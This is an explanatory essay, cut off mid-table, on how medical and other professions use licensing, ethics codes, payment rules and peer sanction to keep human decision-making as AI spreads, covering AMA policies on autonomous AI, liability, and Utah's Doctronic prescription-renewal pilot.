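# How professional and scientific communities keep, or give up, human responsibility for decisions as AI takes on their work

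## What a profession is and how it controls who decides

A profession is an occupation with specialised training, a code of conduct and some power to decide who may practise it. Medicine and law are the standard cases, and engineering and scientific research share many of their features but have less legal backing. Members of all four have long insisted that a qualified person take responsibility for certain decisions, such as what to prescribe, what to file in court, how to design a bridge and which results to publish. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the work that leads up to such decisions, and some systems also make the decisions. Whether a person remains responsible for them depends a good deal on how professions gained authority over these decisions and what happens to someone who ignores that authority.

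The most visible support for that claim is licensing, a legal rule that reserves certain work for people the state has approved. Its reach varies widely by occupation. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6% of all employed people held a licence. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 59.8% in legal occupations, 21.6% in the sciences, 19.1% in architecture and engineering, and 6.4% in computer and mathematical occupations. This last share was slightly below that for food preparation and serving workers.

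### How an occupation wins a task

Sociologists used to define professions by traits such as long training, a body of theory and an ethic of service. Eliot Freidson, who studied American medicine, found the list unhelpful, partly because it was unclear how long the training had to be. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* adds the problem of measuring a doctor's service ideal against a waiter's. Freidson concluded that medicine was distinguished by its dominance over its sphere of work.

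Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, explains how an occupation becomes a profession in Freidson's theory. It first has to show that its work is reliable and valuable, which it can mostly do alone by setting up schools, writing an ethics code and founding an association. It cannot give itself autonomy, meaning freedom from outside direction and evaluation. Autonomy is granted by law, once the public believes, rightly or wrongly, that the occupation puts service first. Wolinsky dates this grant for American medicine to around 1910, when the Flexner report exposed how far practice lagged behind medical knowledge. Organised medicine received near-monopoly powers in exchange for a promise to put this right. Freidson saw a flaw in this arrangement, because nobody outside an autonomous occupation can make it police its members, and it may grow lax while sincerely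 believing that it polices them properly.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott described professions as continually taking work from one another. His central term, jurisdiction, means the set of tasks that a profession claims and others accept as its own. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) applies the idea to journalists and divides jurisdiction into the authority to define a task's standards, to perform the task and to judge the outcome. In one case study, Abbott follows the care of people's personal problems from the mid-nineteenth century, through the rise of psychiatry and psychotherapy, to what he calls the surrender of the clergy.

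Professions compete in these contests mainly through abstract knowledge, which *The professions as an object of study* (2008) identifies as Abbott's most important criterion for a profession. In his scheme, professional work moves from diagnosis through inference to treatment. Inference, the reasoning that connects a particular case to a remedy, is the hardest part for outsiders to copy. Once a task is routine enough for anyone to follow the steps, the profession's control over it weakens.

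A profession's claim to jurisdiction has to succeed in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and it can succeed in law but fail in the workplace. A profession doesn't need full control of a field. It may share the field or let another occupation do the work under its supervision, as physicians do with nurses. Assistive AI, whose output a professional interprets before anyone acts on it, fits this supervised role fairly well. Autonomous AI, whose output takes effect without a professional interpreting it first, does not fit, and a profession that accepts it has given up part of the task.

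In the 1970s the sociologist Marie Haug began to argue that medicine was losing its monopoly over its own knowledge, partly because of computerised algorithms for assessing symptoms. Freidson replied in 1984, in a passage Wolinsky quotes, that members of the profession decide what goes into the computer and that only they can interpret what comes out. He assumed that the computer would only store information and a person would interpret it. Current AI systems also interpret, turning a description of a case into a likely diagnosis or a draft legal argument for someone with no training. Only the authority the law grants the profession remains of Freidson's defence, because it never depended on what the computer could do.

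Richard and Daniel Susskind describe a bargain between society and the professions in *The Future of the Professions*, in a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Sycophantry Masquerading as Bargains*. Society gives professions exclusive rights over important services, along with fair pay, independence and respect. In return, the professions keep their knowledge current, admit only qualified people, enforce standards and put clients' interests ahead of their own. According to a National Academies chapter, the idea appears earlier, in a 1983 account of the founding of Britain's National Health Service, in which doctors supported the service in exchange for continued autonomy.

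The Susskinds expect this bargain to end. They think machines, working alone or with non-specialist users, will take over many of the tasks, and the traditional professions will eventually be dismantled. Hanson thinks no such bargain ever existed. In his view, society hands over something concrete in return for a promise that nobody can check, which he compares to buying an indulgence from the medieval Church. He argues that people defer to professionals because they want to associate with prestige, and that they have long passed over cheaper substitutes, such as nurses for primary care, so a few more substitutes will change little. The law often limits what a nurse may do without a physician, which weakens his example. Still, if Hanson is even partly right, some clients would keep paying for a human professional without any rule requiring it.

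### The four means of control

Licensing is the strongest means of control. The state usually applies it through a licensing board, which grants and withdraws licences. *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) cites a count by the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn in which 75% of US occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners, often nominated by the occupation's own association. Someone who does reserved work without a licence commits unauthorized practice and risks a fine or jail. A licence holder who breaks the rules or exceeds the scope of practice (the acts a given licence allows) can lose the licence and with it the right to earn a living in the field.

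An ethics code comes from a professional body, an association that represents the profession, such as the American Medical Association. On its own, a code has modest force. The association can censure or expel a member, but in many fields practitioners can work without belonging. A code has more force when a court or licensing board adopts its provisions as binding rules, as US state courts have done for lawyers, because a practitioner who breaches them can then lose their licence.

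Insurers, government health programmes and large clients, all outside the profession, hold most of the control that comes through payment. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, explained how insurers gained this control. Insurance removes patients' and physicians' reason to shop around for a better price, so direct control by institutions tends to replace the market. A practitioner who ignores a payer's conditions keeps the licence but loses the fee, and in serious cases the right to bill that payer. A payer can therefore keep people doing a task by paying only when a person performs it, or replace them by paying for a machine to do it, without new legislation.

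Peer sanction is punishment by one's own professional community. Colleagues, hospital boards, local societies and journal editors apply it, and the violator loses reputation, referrals or a place to work. Friedman gives the example of access to hospitals. A physician generally needed approval from the county medical association or the hospital board to practise in an approved hospital, and this made doctors conform on matters well beyond competence. It helped organised medicine hold back prepaid group practice and made physicians reluctant to testify against one another in malpractice suits. The sanction that punishes a careless doctor can therefore also punish one who defies the profession. Few researchers need a licence, so most of the discipline they face comes from peers.

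### Two explanations of licensing

Economists have two standing explanations of why states license occupations, and both took shape around 1960 in arguments about medicine.

Arrow's explanation starts with the buyer's ignorance. A patient cannot test a treatment before undergoing it, and people are severely ill too rarely to learn from experience. The patient is in effect buying information, and a buyer who knew enough to value it would already have it. Insurance against a failed treatment would solve the problem, but hardly anyone sells it. Arrow argued that when a market fails in this way, other institutions develop to fill part of the gap. Patients delegate decisions to the physician, physicians accept an obligation to put the patient first, and strict entry requirements reduce the patient's uncertainty about quality. He considered the rival theory, that the profession is a monopoly seeking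 to raise its members' incomes, and judged it much less tenable. Physicians no doubt liked restricted entry, he wrote, but the public pressure needed to get it "must come from deeper causes".

He conceded that licensing has some drawbacks. Licensing laws bar anyone but physicians from any act that counts as medical practice, so expensive physicians spend time on tasks that people with less training could do. The economist Reuben Kessel also pointed out to him that a licence guarantees training but not continued good performance as medical technology changes.

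Friedman observed that customers cheated by a bad plumber or doctor seldom lobby for licensing laws. The pressure "invariably comes from members of the occupation itself". Producers care intensely about the rules of their one trade, while consumers spread their attention over thousands of purchases, so legislators mostly hear from producers. If customers' ignorance were the real problem, he argued, it would be enough for the state to certify some practitioners and let people hire others at their own risk. He also pointed to rules with no plausible link to quality, such as a citizenship requirement for doctors. Although Hitler's rise drove a great many professionals out of Germany and Austria, the United States admitted no more foreign-trained physicians in the five years after 1933 than in the five years before. Friedman thought most physicians sincerely believed in high standards, a belief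 that also suited their interests, and he did not accuse them of plotting to raise their incomes. The part of his argument most relevant to AI is his claim that control over entry let the profession "restrict technological and organizational changes" in medicine.

Later economists measured some of this. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2013) used a specially designed national survey and found that 29% of US employees held a licence, and that licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages. Their earlier working paper put the premium at about 14%. The lower official share for 2025 comes from a different survey, so it doesn't show that licensing has declined. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that licensing cuts the supply of labour in an occupation by 17–27% on average.

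A wage premium fits Friedman's account, but it does not refute Arrow's, because better practitioners would also earn more. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2019) tried to distinguish between the two accounts by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. Their model allowed licensing to raise demand by improving quality, as well as to restrict supply. They estimated that licensing reduces occupational surplus, roughly the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation, by a net 12%. This is evidence against the client-protection view for the occupations they could compare. However, every state licenses physicians and lawyers, so the method provides the least evidence about the professions where Arrow's argument is strongest.

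Arrow's and Friedman's accounts each imply a forecast about AI, though neither was writing about it. If licensing protects clients, the demand for a human decision-maker should depend on how hard the service is to judge and how much harm a mistake would do. Good evidence that a machine performs as well as a practitioner should weaken that demand, as should a credible guarantee. Arrow noted that a patient with ideal insurance, who in effect paid only for results, would have no reason to worry that the doctor knew more. Nor would a client using a machine whose maker covered the losses have reason to worry about knowing less. Professionals would also hold back from using unproven tools, even if the tools saved them money.

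If licensing protects income, members of a profession would oppose a machine that lets outsiders sell their service and adopt one they can bill for. Evidence of the machine's accuracy would have little effect on either decision. Members would especially favor rules that require human review, meaning a check by a qualified person before or after the output takes effect, as long as someone pays for the review.

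The two explanations often predict the same behavior, since a new system is often both unproven and a threat to someone's fees. Their predictions differ when a well-tested system would reduce members' income or a poorly tested one would increase it. In those cases, the conduct of professional bodies shows which explanation fits better.

### Why it matters that institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason beyond the quality of the service to care whether humans make decisions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. Officials apply rules with discretion, and soldiers can refuse an order. A state funded by taxes on its citizens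 has to keep them productive and reasonably content, whereas one funded by oil has less need to. If AI replaces people throughout these systems, institutions could gradually serve human interests less well, even if every AI system does what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the replacement of people by AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to one that hands decisions to machines. They discuss the economy, culture and the state in detail, and suggest that similar arguments could apply to law and research. A professional's power to refuse to sign is a small example of the discretion they describe. A licensing requirement also eases the competitive pressure, because no firm can gain by dropping the professional if the law forbids every firm to do so. This holds even if the rule exists mainly to protect incomes, although such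 a rule would probably last only as long as keeping the human was profitable. Kulveit and colleagues are wary of relying on regulation, because they expect companies that profit from replacing people to use the proceeds to change the rules.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that scenarios of this type assume society does nothing to hinder technical progress, which is unlikely in the real world. Professions are among the groups more likely to hinder it. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes a different loss, in which professions may stop producing people who know enough to check AI's work. It argues that regulation and strong professional associations can partly counteract this loss, even while market forces favour replacing experts with AI. It considers software engineering, financial analysis and legal research among the more vulnerable fields, partly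 because they are less regulated than medicine.

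## Organized medicine's rule that a physician must decide

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, adopted its first policy on AI in 2018. Delegates from state and specialty medical societies vote on its policies, which mostly commit the AMA to lobbying. The AMA cannot grant or withdraw a licence, so a policy changes what a doctor or a company may do only if a legislature, licensing board or payer acts on it. The AMA's leaders publicly describe a firm rule that a physician decides, but its policies are less strict, and in June 2026 the delegates passed up a chance to make the two match.

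### From "augmented intelligence" to the "qualified human"

The 2018 policy, numbered H-480.940, uses the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The AMA had explained this choice in a report to its board the month before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. The term implies that software adds to a physician's thinking and doesn't replace it. In the AMA's announcement, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician".

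*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution drafted for the AMA's delegates, reprints AMA policy H-480.940. The policy commits the AMA to involve practising physicians in designing AI tools, to promote tools that are transparent and checked for bias, and to explore questions such as liability. Nothing in it reserves decisions for physicians. However, a resolution put to the Kentucky Medical Association (2026) cites the policy as establishing that AI must enhance physicians' decision-making, a clause that the reprinted text lacks. The Kentucky resolution uses this reading to support a demand that the treating physician keep "ultimate authority" over every AI recommendation.

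A second policy, H-480.939, followed in 2019 and dealt mainly with payment and liability. The AMA presented it as a way to improve care and lower costs while supporting physicians' professional satisfaction. Under this policy, regulators should match oversight to the risk of harm, considering the level of automation among other factors. The AMA also opposes insurers, hospitals or governments making the use of AI a condition of licensure or payment. One clause concerns developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis and treatment, so the AMA was already planning for machines that would act without a physician.

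The rule about who decides took longer. In June 2024, MDedge reported, AMA delegates debated AI intensely but failed to agree and postponed the matter until November. One of the disputed resolutions would have made "augmented intelligence" the preferred term, to reflect the idea that these tools support physicians' decisions rather than make them. At the November meeting, the *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2024) recommended adopting an amended board report on AI. The board report has the same title as the policy now numbered H-480.931.

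H-480.931 requires clinical decisions influenced by AI to include specified points at which a "qualified human" can intervene. It defines this person as a licensed physician trained to "independently provide the same medical service without the aid of AI". The physician should apply their own judgment earlier in the care plan as the potential harm to the patient increases.

This definition is demanding. A nurse practitioner does not qualify, even in a state that lets nurse practitioners provide the service alone. A physician qualifies only for services they could perform unaided, so a family doctor who cannot read retinal scans could not oversee a system that reads them. Nobody would be qualified to oversee a system that does something no physician can do, such as finding a pattern in an image that human readers cannot see. If physicians lose their skill at ordinary tasks they have handed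 to AI, fewer of them will qualify to oversee those tasks.

The next sentence of the policy is much looser: "With few exceptions, there generally should be a qualified human in the loop". The clause does not list the exceptions or specify who may grant them, and "generally" weakens it further. The physician also need only be able to intervene or override the system, so one who could have stopped a prescription but never looked at it would arguably satisfy the wording. Legislators could cite the clause to support either allowing or forbidding AI to renew low-risk prescriptions. An absolute rule, however, would have contradicted the 2019 policy, which had already assigned liability for autonomous systems.

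### How a proposed ban became a list of conditions

By early 2026, Utah had begun a pilot in which an AI system renewed prescriptions. That March, Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, submitted a resolution to the American Medical Association's (AMA's) section for doctors in private practice. It asked the AMA to draft two model laws that state legislatures could adopt. One would declare that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The other would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of the licensing boards, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

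Tyroch's proposal reached the AMA's annual meeting in June as Resolution 246, and the delegates considered it together with two others. Resolution 238 called for the AMA to lobby for a ban on AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool. It matched a policy the Texas Medical Association had just approved, and Pierce writes in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the association had asked its delegation to bring such a resolution. Resolution 249 instead called for an appropriate body to license autonomous clinical AI, which would then operate under direct physician supervision.

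The committee that heard testimony recommended the Texas ban, along with a study of how autonomous AI might be licensed. The delegates changed this. According to the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), they kept the title "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence" but replaced the prohibition with conditions. The AMA will now lobby for laws under which autonomous and semiautonomous tools must:

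- work within the physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician
- respect continuity of care
- have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective
- be subject to relevant regulation, including on liability and documentation
- adhere to the AMA's existing AI policy

The delegates adopted neither of Tyroch's model laws. On licensure, they asked only for the study, which is also to consider the effects on the profession and the patient-physician relationship.

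*AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports part of the debate. Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, repeated another delegate's story of a program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin level of 11.2 for a measure of long-term blood sugar and diagnosed diabetes. A doctor reading the chart would probably catch this error, but a second-hand story about one unnamed program is weak evidence of how often such errors happen. Leanna Knight, a delegate for residents and fellows, feared that poor communities would get "algorithmic care" while others still saw physicians. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, preferred further study to a resolution. She said her academy supports AI where physicians can verify the output, but argued that renewing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and depression is more than an administrative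 transaction.

The most important of the adopted conditions, which requires the treating physician's direction, mainly determines who controls the system and puts much weaker limits on how independently it acts. A physician could meet the condition by directing a system to renew a whole class of prescriptions for a practice's patients, without ever reading the individual renewals. A company that sold the same service directly to the public, with no treating physician, could not meet it however accurate its system was.

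Both explanations of licensing from the previous section can account for this. Patients gain from having someone in charge who knows their history, and medical practices gain protection from an outside competitor while remaining free to use its software. But if the client-protection explanation were right, we would expect the first condition to lapse once the data were good enough. The resolution has no provision for that, so good data would satisfy the third condition but the first would still apply.

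The AMA uses the same language against human competitors. At the same meeting, delegates renewed its opposition to letting advanced practice nurses in the veterans' health system work outside "physician-led" teams. In a passage on investigations of doctors who prescribe controlled substances, the committee gave as one reason for the AMA's support of state licensure that medical boards are "comprised almost entirely of physicians". These positions suggest that the AMA's stance on AI continues an older defence of its jurisdiction and depends fairly little on facts about AI. They don't prove that income is the motive, because people who sincerely believe that physicians are the best judges of medical competence would want the same boards.

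The AMA's press release on the meeting was stricter than the resolution its delegates had adopted. It described AI as "an assistive tool" and ruled it out as an autonomous decision-maker, although the resolution sets terms for autonomous tools. The release also covered new policies on insurers' use of AI and on clinical decision support, which is software that offers physicians recommendations.

The decision-support policy may do more for physicians' control than the resolution on autonomy. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA will promote tools that give physicians enough information to judge a recommendation, which may include its data sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence. The AMA will also work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for validating these tools, and encourage medical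 schools to teach their limits. A report by the AMA's science council had warned of opaque reasoning and of generative models that confabulate, or produce plausible falsehoods. A physician who cannot see why a system recommends a drug has to rework the case from the start to check the recommendation. The delegates asked less of their own members, making prior training "highly recommended" but not required for physicians who use AI to write medical records.

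### Earned authority and the refusal of a licence

In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that defends the physician's role on different grounds. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports the framework's argument that individual tasks will change while physicians' enduring responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology, "remain remarkably stable". Because these responsibilities are harder to test than a diagnosis, physicians' claim to them is safer from competition but also harder to verify.

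An opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* had argued that same week that autonomous AI would soon do much of medicine's cognitive work better than doctors. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, responded by asking whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. He thought not, and called medicine an art. He may have meant only that a test is a small part of a doctor's work. But his answer is a risky way to defend doctors' jurisdiction, because laws against unauthorized practice apply to a machine's maker only if what the machine does counts as practising medicine. The more of diagnosis the AMA excludes from the practice of medicine, the more of it an unlicensed company may sell. The June resolution, by contrast, lists diagnostics among the functions that a treating physician must direct.

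The AMA issued another framework in October, this time for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, its central principle is that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence, and it sets out four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure. This is close to what Arrow's account of licensing implies, but much depends on who judges the evidence, because if physicians do, they keep the power to block their own replacement.

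In November the AMA adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, whatever the evidence, and summed it up in the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". The AMA added in a press release that AI can augment physicians but that nobody should call it "doctor". Delaware's legislature had acted on the same idea months earlier. BillTrack50's *DE HB191* lists the state's bill as passed on 24 March 2026. The bill's text (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) bars any "nonhuman entity" from certification to practise medicine and protects titles including "Nurse" and "Doctor".

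The October principle and the November policy can be reconciled. A physician's licence covers a wide scope of practice, while an AI system might earn authority over a single task, such as adjusting the dose of one drug. A licence also controls a doctor partly through the threat of losing a career, and software has no career to lose. That is a fair reason to refuse a physician's licence even to an extremely accurate system, but a much weaker reason to refuse a licence to the company that runs it, because the company has revenue at stake. It is also not a reason to avoid testing AI the way examiners test doctors, a possibility that Owens reports the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, raised in a discussion paper in August.

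### Bills that need no physician's licence

Some legislative efforts to open medicine to autonomous AI would do so without making AI a licensed physician. One is the federal bill H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025. Federal drug law requires a prescription from a practitioner whom the law permits to prescribe. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would allow an AI system to count as a "practitioner" if state law authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it.

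Because both conditions must hold, each state could still keep AI out by doing nothing. The federal condition is looser than the word "approved" suggests. Under one accepted route, known as 510(k), a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often takes no new clinical trial. Another accepted route is emergency authorisation by the FDA.

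Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, updated in April 2026, shows that David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill without cosponsors on 7 January 2025. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day, and Legisletter lists no later action. Tyroch nevertheless cited the bill among her reasons for seeking model laws, along with the Utah pilot and a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy organisation in Austin, Texas.

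Cicero's model bill, the AI Medical Services Act, provides for an autonomous AI provider. A model bill can matter more than a stalled federal one because a sympathetic legislator in any state can introduce it with little drafting. Tyroch wanted the AMA to write model bills too, but for the opposite purpose. After the June vote, the AMA had instructions to lobby for its conditions but none to draft the two laws she had proposed.

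Iowa's House Study Bill 766 shows how a state might license AI without calling it a physician. The bill would license corporate or legal entities that operate clinical AI services and create a separate "board of autonomous medical practice". It also describes a less independent kind of AI, whose suggestions a "provider or user" is expected to review. The user could be a patient with no medical training, whereas H-480.931 requires the reviewer to be a physician who could do the work alone.

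A rule that AI cannot be licensed as a physician might not stop such a scheme, because the company would hold a different kind of licence. The new board could also move the decision away from the existing medical boards, whose physician majorities the AMA values, though how far would depend on the new board's members. Which body judges AI may matter more to the profession than whether AI can have a physician's title.

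### Authority for physicians, liability for developers

The AMA's liability policy starts from the sensible principle that liability should give whoever best knows an AI system's risks, and can best prevent harm, a reason to prevent it. Under the 2019 policy, hospitals and insurers that force physicians to use a system should therefore take on the liability if the mandate prevents physicians from reducing the risk. Developers of autonomous AI must accept liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis" and carry suitable insurance. Policy H-480.931 repeats these clauses and adds that physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.

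The developer clause made sense when an autonomous system meant one that acted with no physician involved. Since June 2026, the AMA has also wanted autonomous tools to act at the treating physician's direction. Under these policies, the physician would direct the tool, but its developer would be liable if it failed.

Kentucky's physicians considered both parts of this arrangement at one meeting in August 2026. One was the resolution on the treating physician's ultimate authority. The other was the Kentucky Medical Association's *Protecting Physicians from Proprietary Clinical Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), which came from the Greater Louisville Medical Society. Its preamble cites AI that insurers and software vendors deploy. Physicians have the strongest claim to protection when others chose the tools for them.

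There is a good case for the AMA's division of authority and liability. A physician cannot inspect or repair a commercial model and sees only a small share of its errors, while the developer can collect errors from every clinic that uses the system and correct them all at once. Medicine already separates authority from liability elsewhere. A cardiologist decides to implant a pacemaker, and the manufacturer can be liable if a defective battery fails. If physicians had to pay for hidden faults in AI, careful ones would redo its work or refuse to use it, and patients would lose much of the benefit. A developer that expects to pay for failures also has a strong reason to test its system before selling it. The AMA similarly defended its October liability framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

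However, a physician's final say protects a patient partly because the physician has something to lose. People already show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A physician who expects the developer to pay for errors has less reason to resist that bias. The word "directly" in the developer clause also leaves unclear who is liable in the most common hard case, when a physician accepts a system's wrong diagnosis. Developers will want control over the decisions they are liable for. They may use contracts to limit when a physician can override the system, or look for customers in places where the law doesn't require a physician.

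The AMA's general principle works better in these cases than its specific clause about developers. If a system misreads scans from one brand of scanner, only the developer is likely to notice the pattern, and it should pay. If the system recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic, and only the physician has seen the paper record of the allergy, the physician is better placed to prevent the harm, even if the system counts as autonomous. The division therefore works well for faults that a physician could not have seen, but poorly for errors that the physician directing the tool should have caught.

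Arrow's point about ideal insurance raises another difficulty for the AMA. If developers accepted the liability the AMA wants them to accept, they would weaken one of the better arguments for requiring a physician, though not eliminate it, because money compensates poorly for lost health.

Medical bodies abroad have taken similar positions. The World Medical Association, a federation of national associations that includes the AMA, adopted a statement on "augmented intelligence" in 2019. Like the AMA, it can only make recommendations. The UK's General Medical Council has much more power over doctors, because it keeps the medical register and can bring proceedings that lead to a doctor's removal from it. Its guidance holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI, but the council has no comparable power over software companies.

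The British case separates professional discipline from the payment of damages, which the word "liability" tends to blur. A doctor can answer to the regulator for a careless decision while a hospital or manufacturer pays the patient's damages. This arrangement would resolve much of the tension in the AMA's position, since physicians would keep a personal stake in the decisions they claim the right to make, while developers would pay for faults in their products. The AMA's liability clauses are compatible with it, but they leave open whether a physician shielded from damages would still have to answer to a licensing board.

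## Utah's AI prescriptions and the medical board that was overruled

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend a pilot in which an AI system renewed prescriptions, and the state refused the next day. Unlike some licensing boards, Utah's only advises the agency that issues and withdraws licences, the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The division's director had signed the contract for the pilot six months earlier.

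### How Utah set its own rules aside

A 2024 state law, SB 149, created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and put it in charge of a regulatory sandbox, a programme that waives certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The office argues that most of Utah's rules predate AI, so they can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by a year each time. The head of the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. The office can waive only state rules, so federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

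Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39, was the first company to get such a waiver for prescribing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, it carries signatures from October 2025. Officials announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

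A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled, then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days, labelled as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Each renewal costs $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

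*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, puts the number of drugs at 192, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The list ranges from vitamin D and hay-fever tablets to blood thinners, and at first it included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. It excludes controlled substances and injections.

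The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review a monthly sample of 5–10%. The system becomes autonomous in the second phase, when a patient may have taken the drug before anyone checks the decision. The agreement lists rates for the company to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum the system has to reach.

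The waiver also protects physicians. Each renewal names a physician who works for Doctronic. The division promised not to discipline that physician for relying on the system, provided the physician served only as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". Patients kept the right to sue, but the named physician's licence was largely protected, which is nearly the reverse of the British arrangement.

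### The letter and the reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent its letter on 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members (eight physicians and three physician assistants). The signatories wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without this, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They strongly recommended immediate suspension "pending further discussion".

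In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office declined to suspend the pilot because it was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board served "in an advisory capacity". They invited the board to examine the data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists. A footnote added that letters like the board's may come only out of public meetings, and that doing business elsewhere sidesteps the intent of Utah's open-meetings law.

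The footnote has some merit, since the law exists to let citizens watch public bodies deliberate, and most of the board had signed. But it concerns only how the members spoke. It also fits poorly with the state's own conduct, since the office classifies companies' applications as protected records, and the state did not dispute in its reply that the board had heard of this one too late.

The directors' main reason for refusing to suspend the pilot, that physicians were still checking everything, holds only for the first phase. The later phases remove that review, and board members had objected to renewals without a clinician's judgment. The state had the better argument about suspension in April, when there was little urgency, but the board's argument was stronger about what should happen before phase two.

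The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded to the medical argument in a memorandum on 6 May. It pointed out that in ordinary practices a covering clinician often clears refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. This is a fair reply to the board, which had described how renewals ought to happen. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, and that a text conversation cannot replace an examination or a pharmacist who knows the patient.

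The memorandum is less convincing on the choice of drugs. The office argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most, but it then proposed removing flecainide from the list and requiring laboratory results for blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which were also on it. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about several of the drugs. The office had also read Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement had preserved patients' right to sue, but the company's terms might have limited their damages to $200.

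The board's sharpest charge, made without evidence, was that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients. The directors replied that the state had no interest in any company's finances and did not promote private companies. The claim about promotion is hard to believe, given the Utah Department of Commerce's press release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), in which Doctronic's co-chief executive hoped other states would follow Utah's lead. But promoting a company is not evidence that any official stood to gain financially from it.

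Physicians have financial motives too, though for refills they are probably weak. Practices often renew prescriptions without charging, and Doctronic's proposal cited an AMA article on how much of physicians' time the task takes. But a doctor who requires a visit before renewing does get paid for it, and a precedent for autonomous prescribing could threaten much more than income from refills. The system was also unproven at renewing prescriptions. Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which both founders co-wrote. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but urgent care is a poor guide to managing a chronic illness over years. The board's letter is therefore what we would expect whether licensing serves to protect clients or to protect professionals' income, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

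### Five months of results

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report them as percentages, without the number of cases. Because the percentages have different denominators, the last column below gives each as a share of all cases.

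| Outcome | Reported share | Denominator | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
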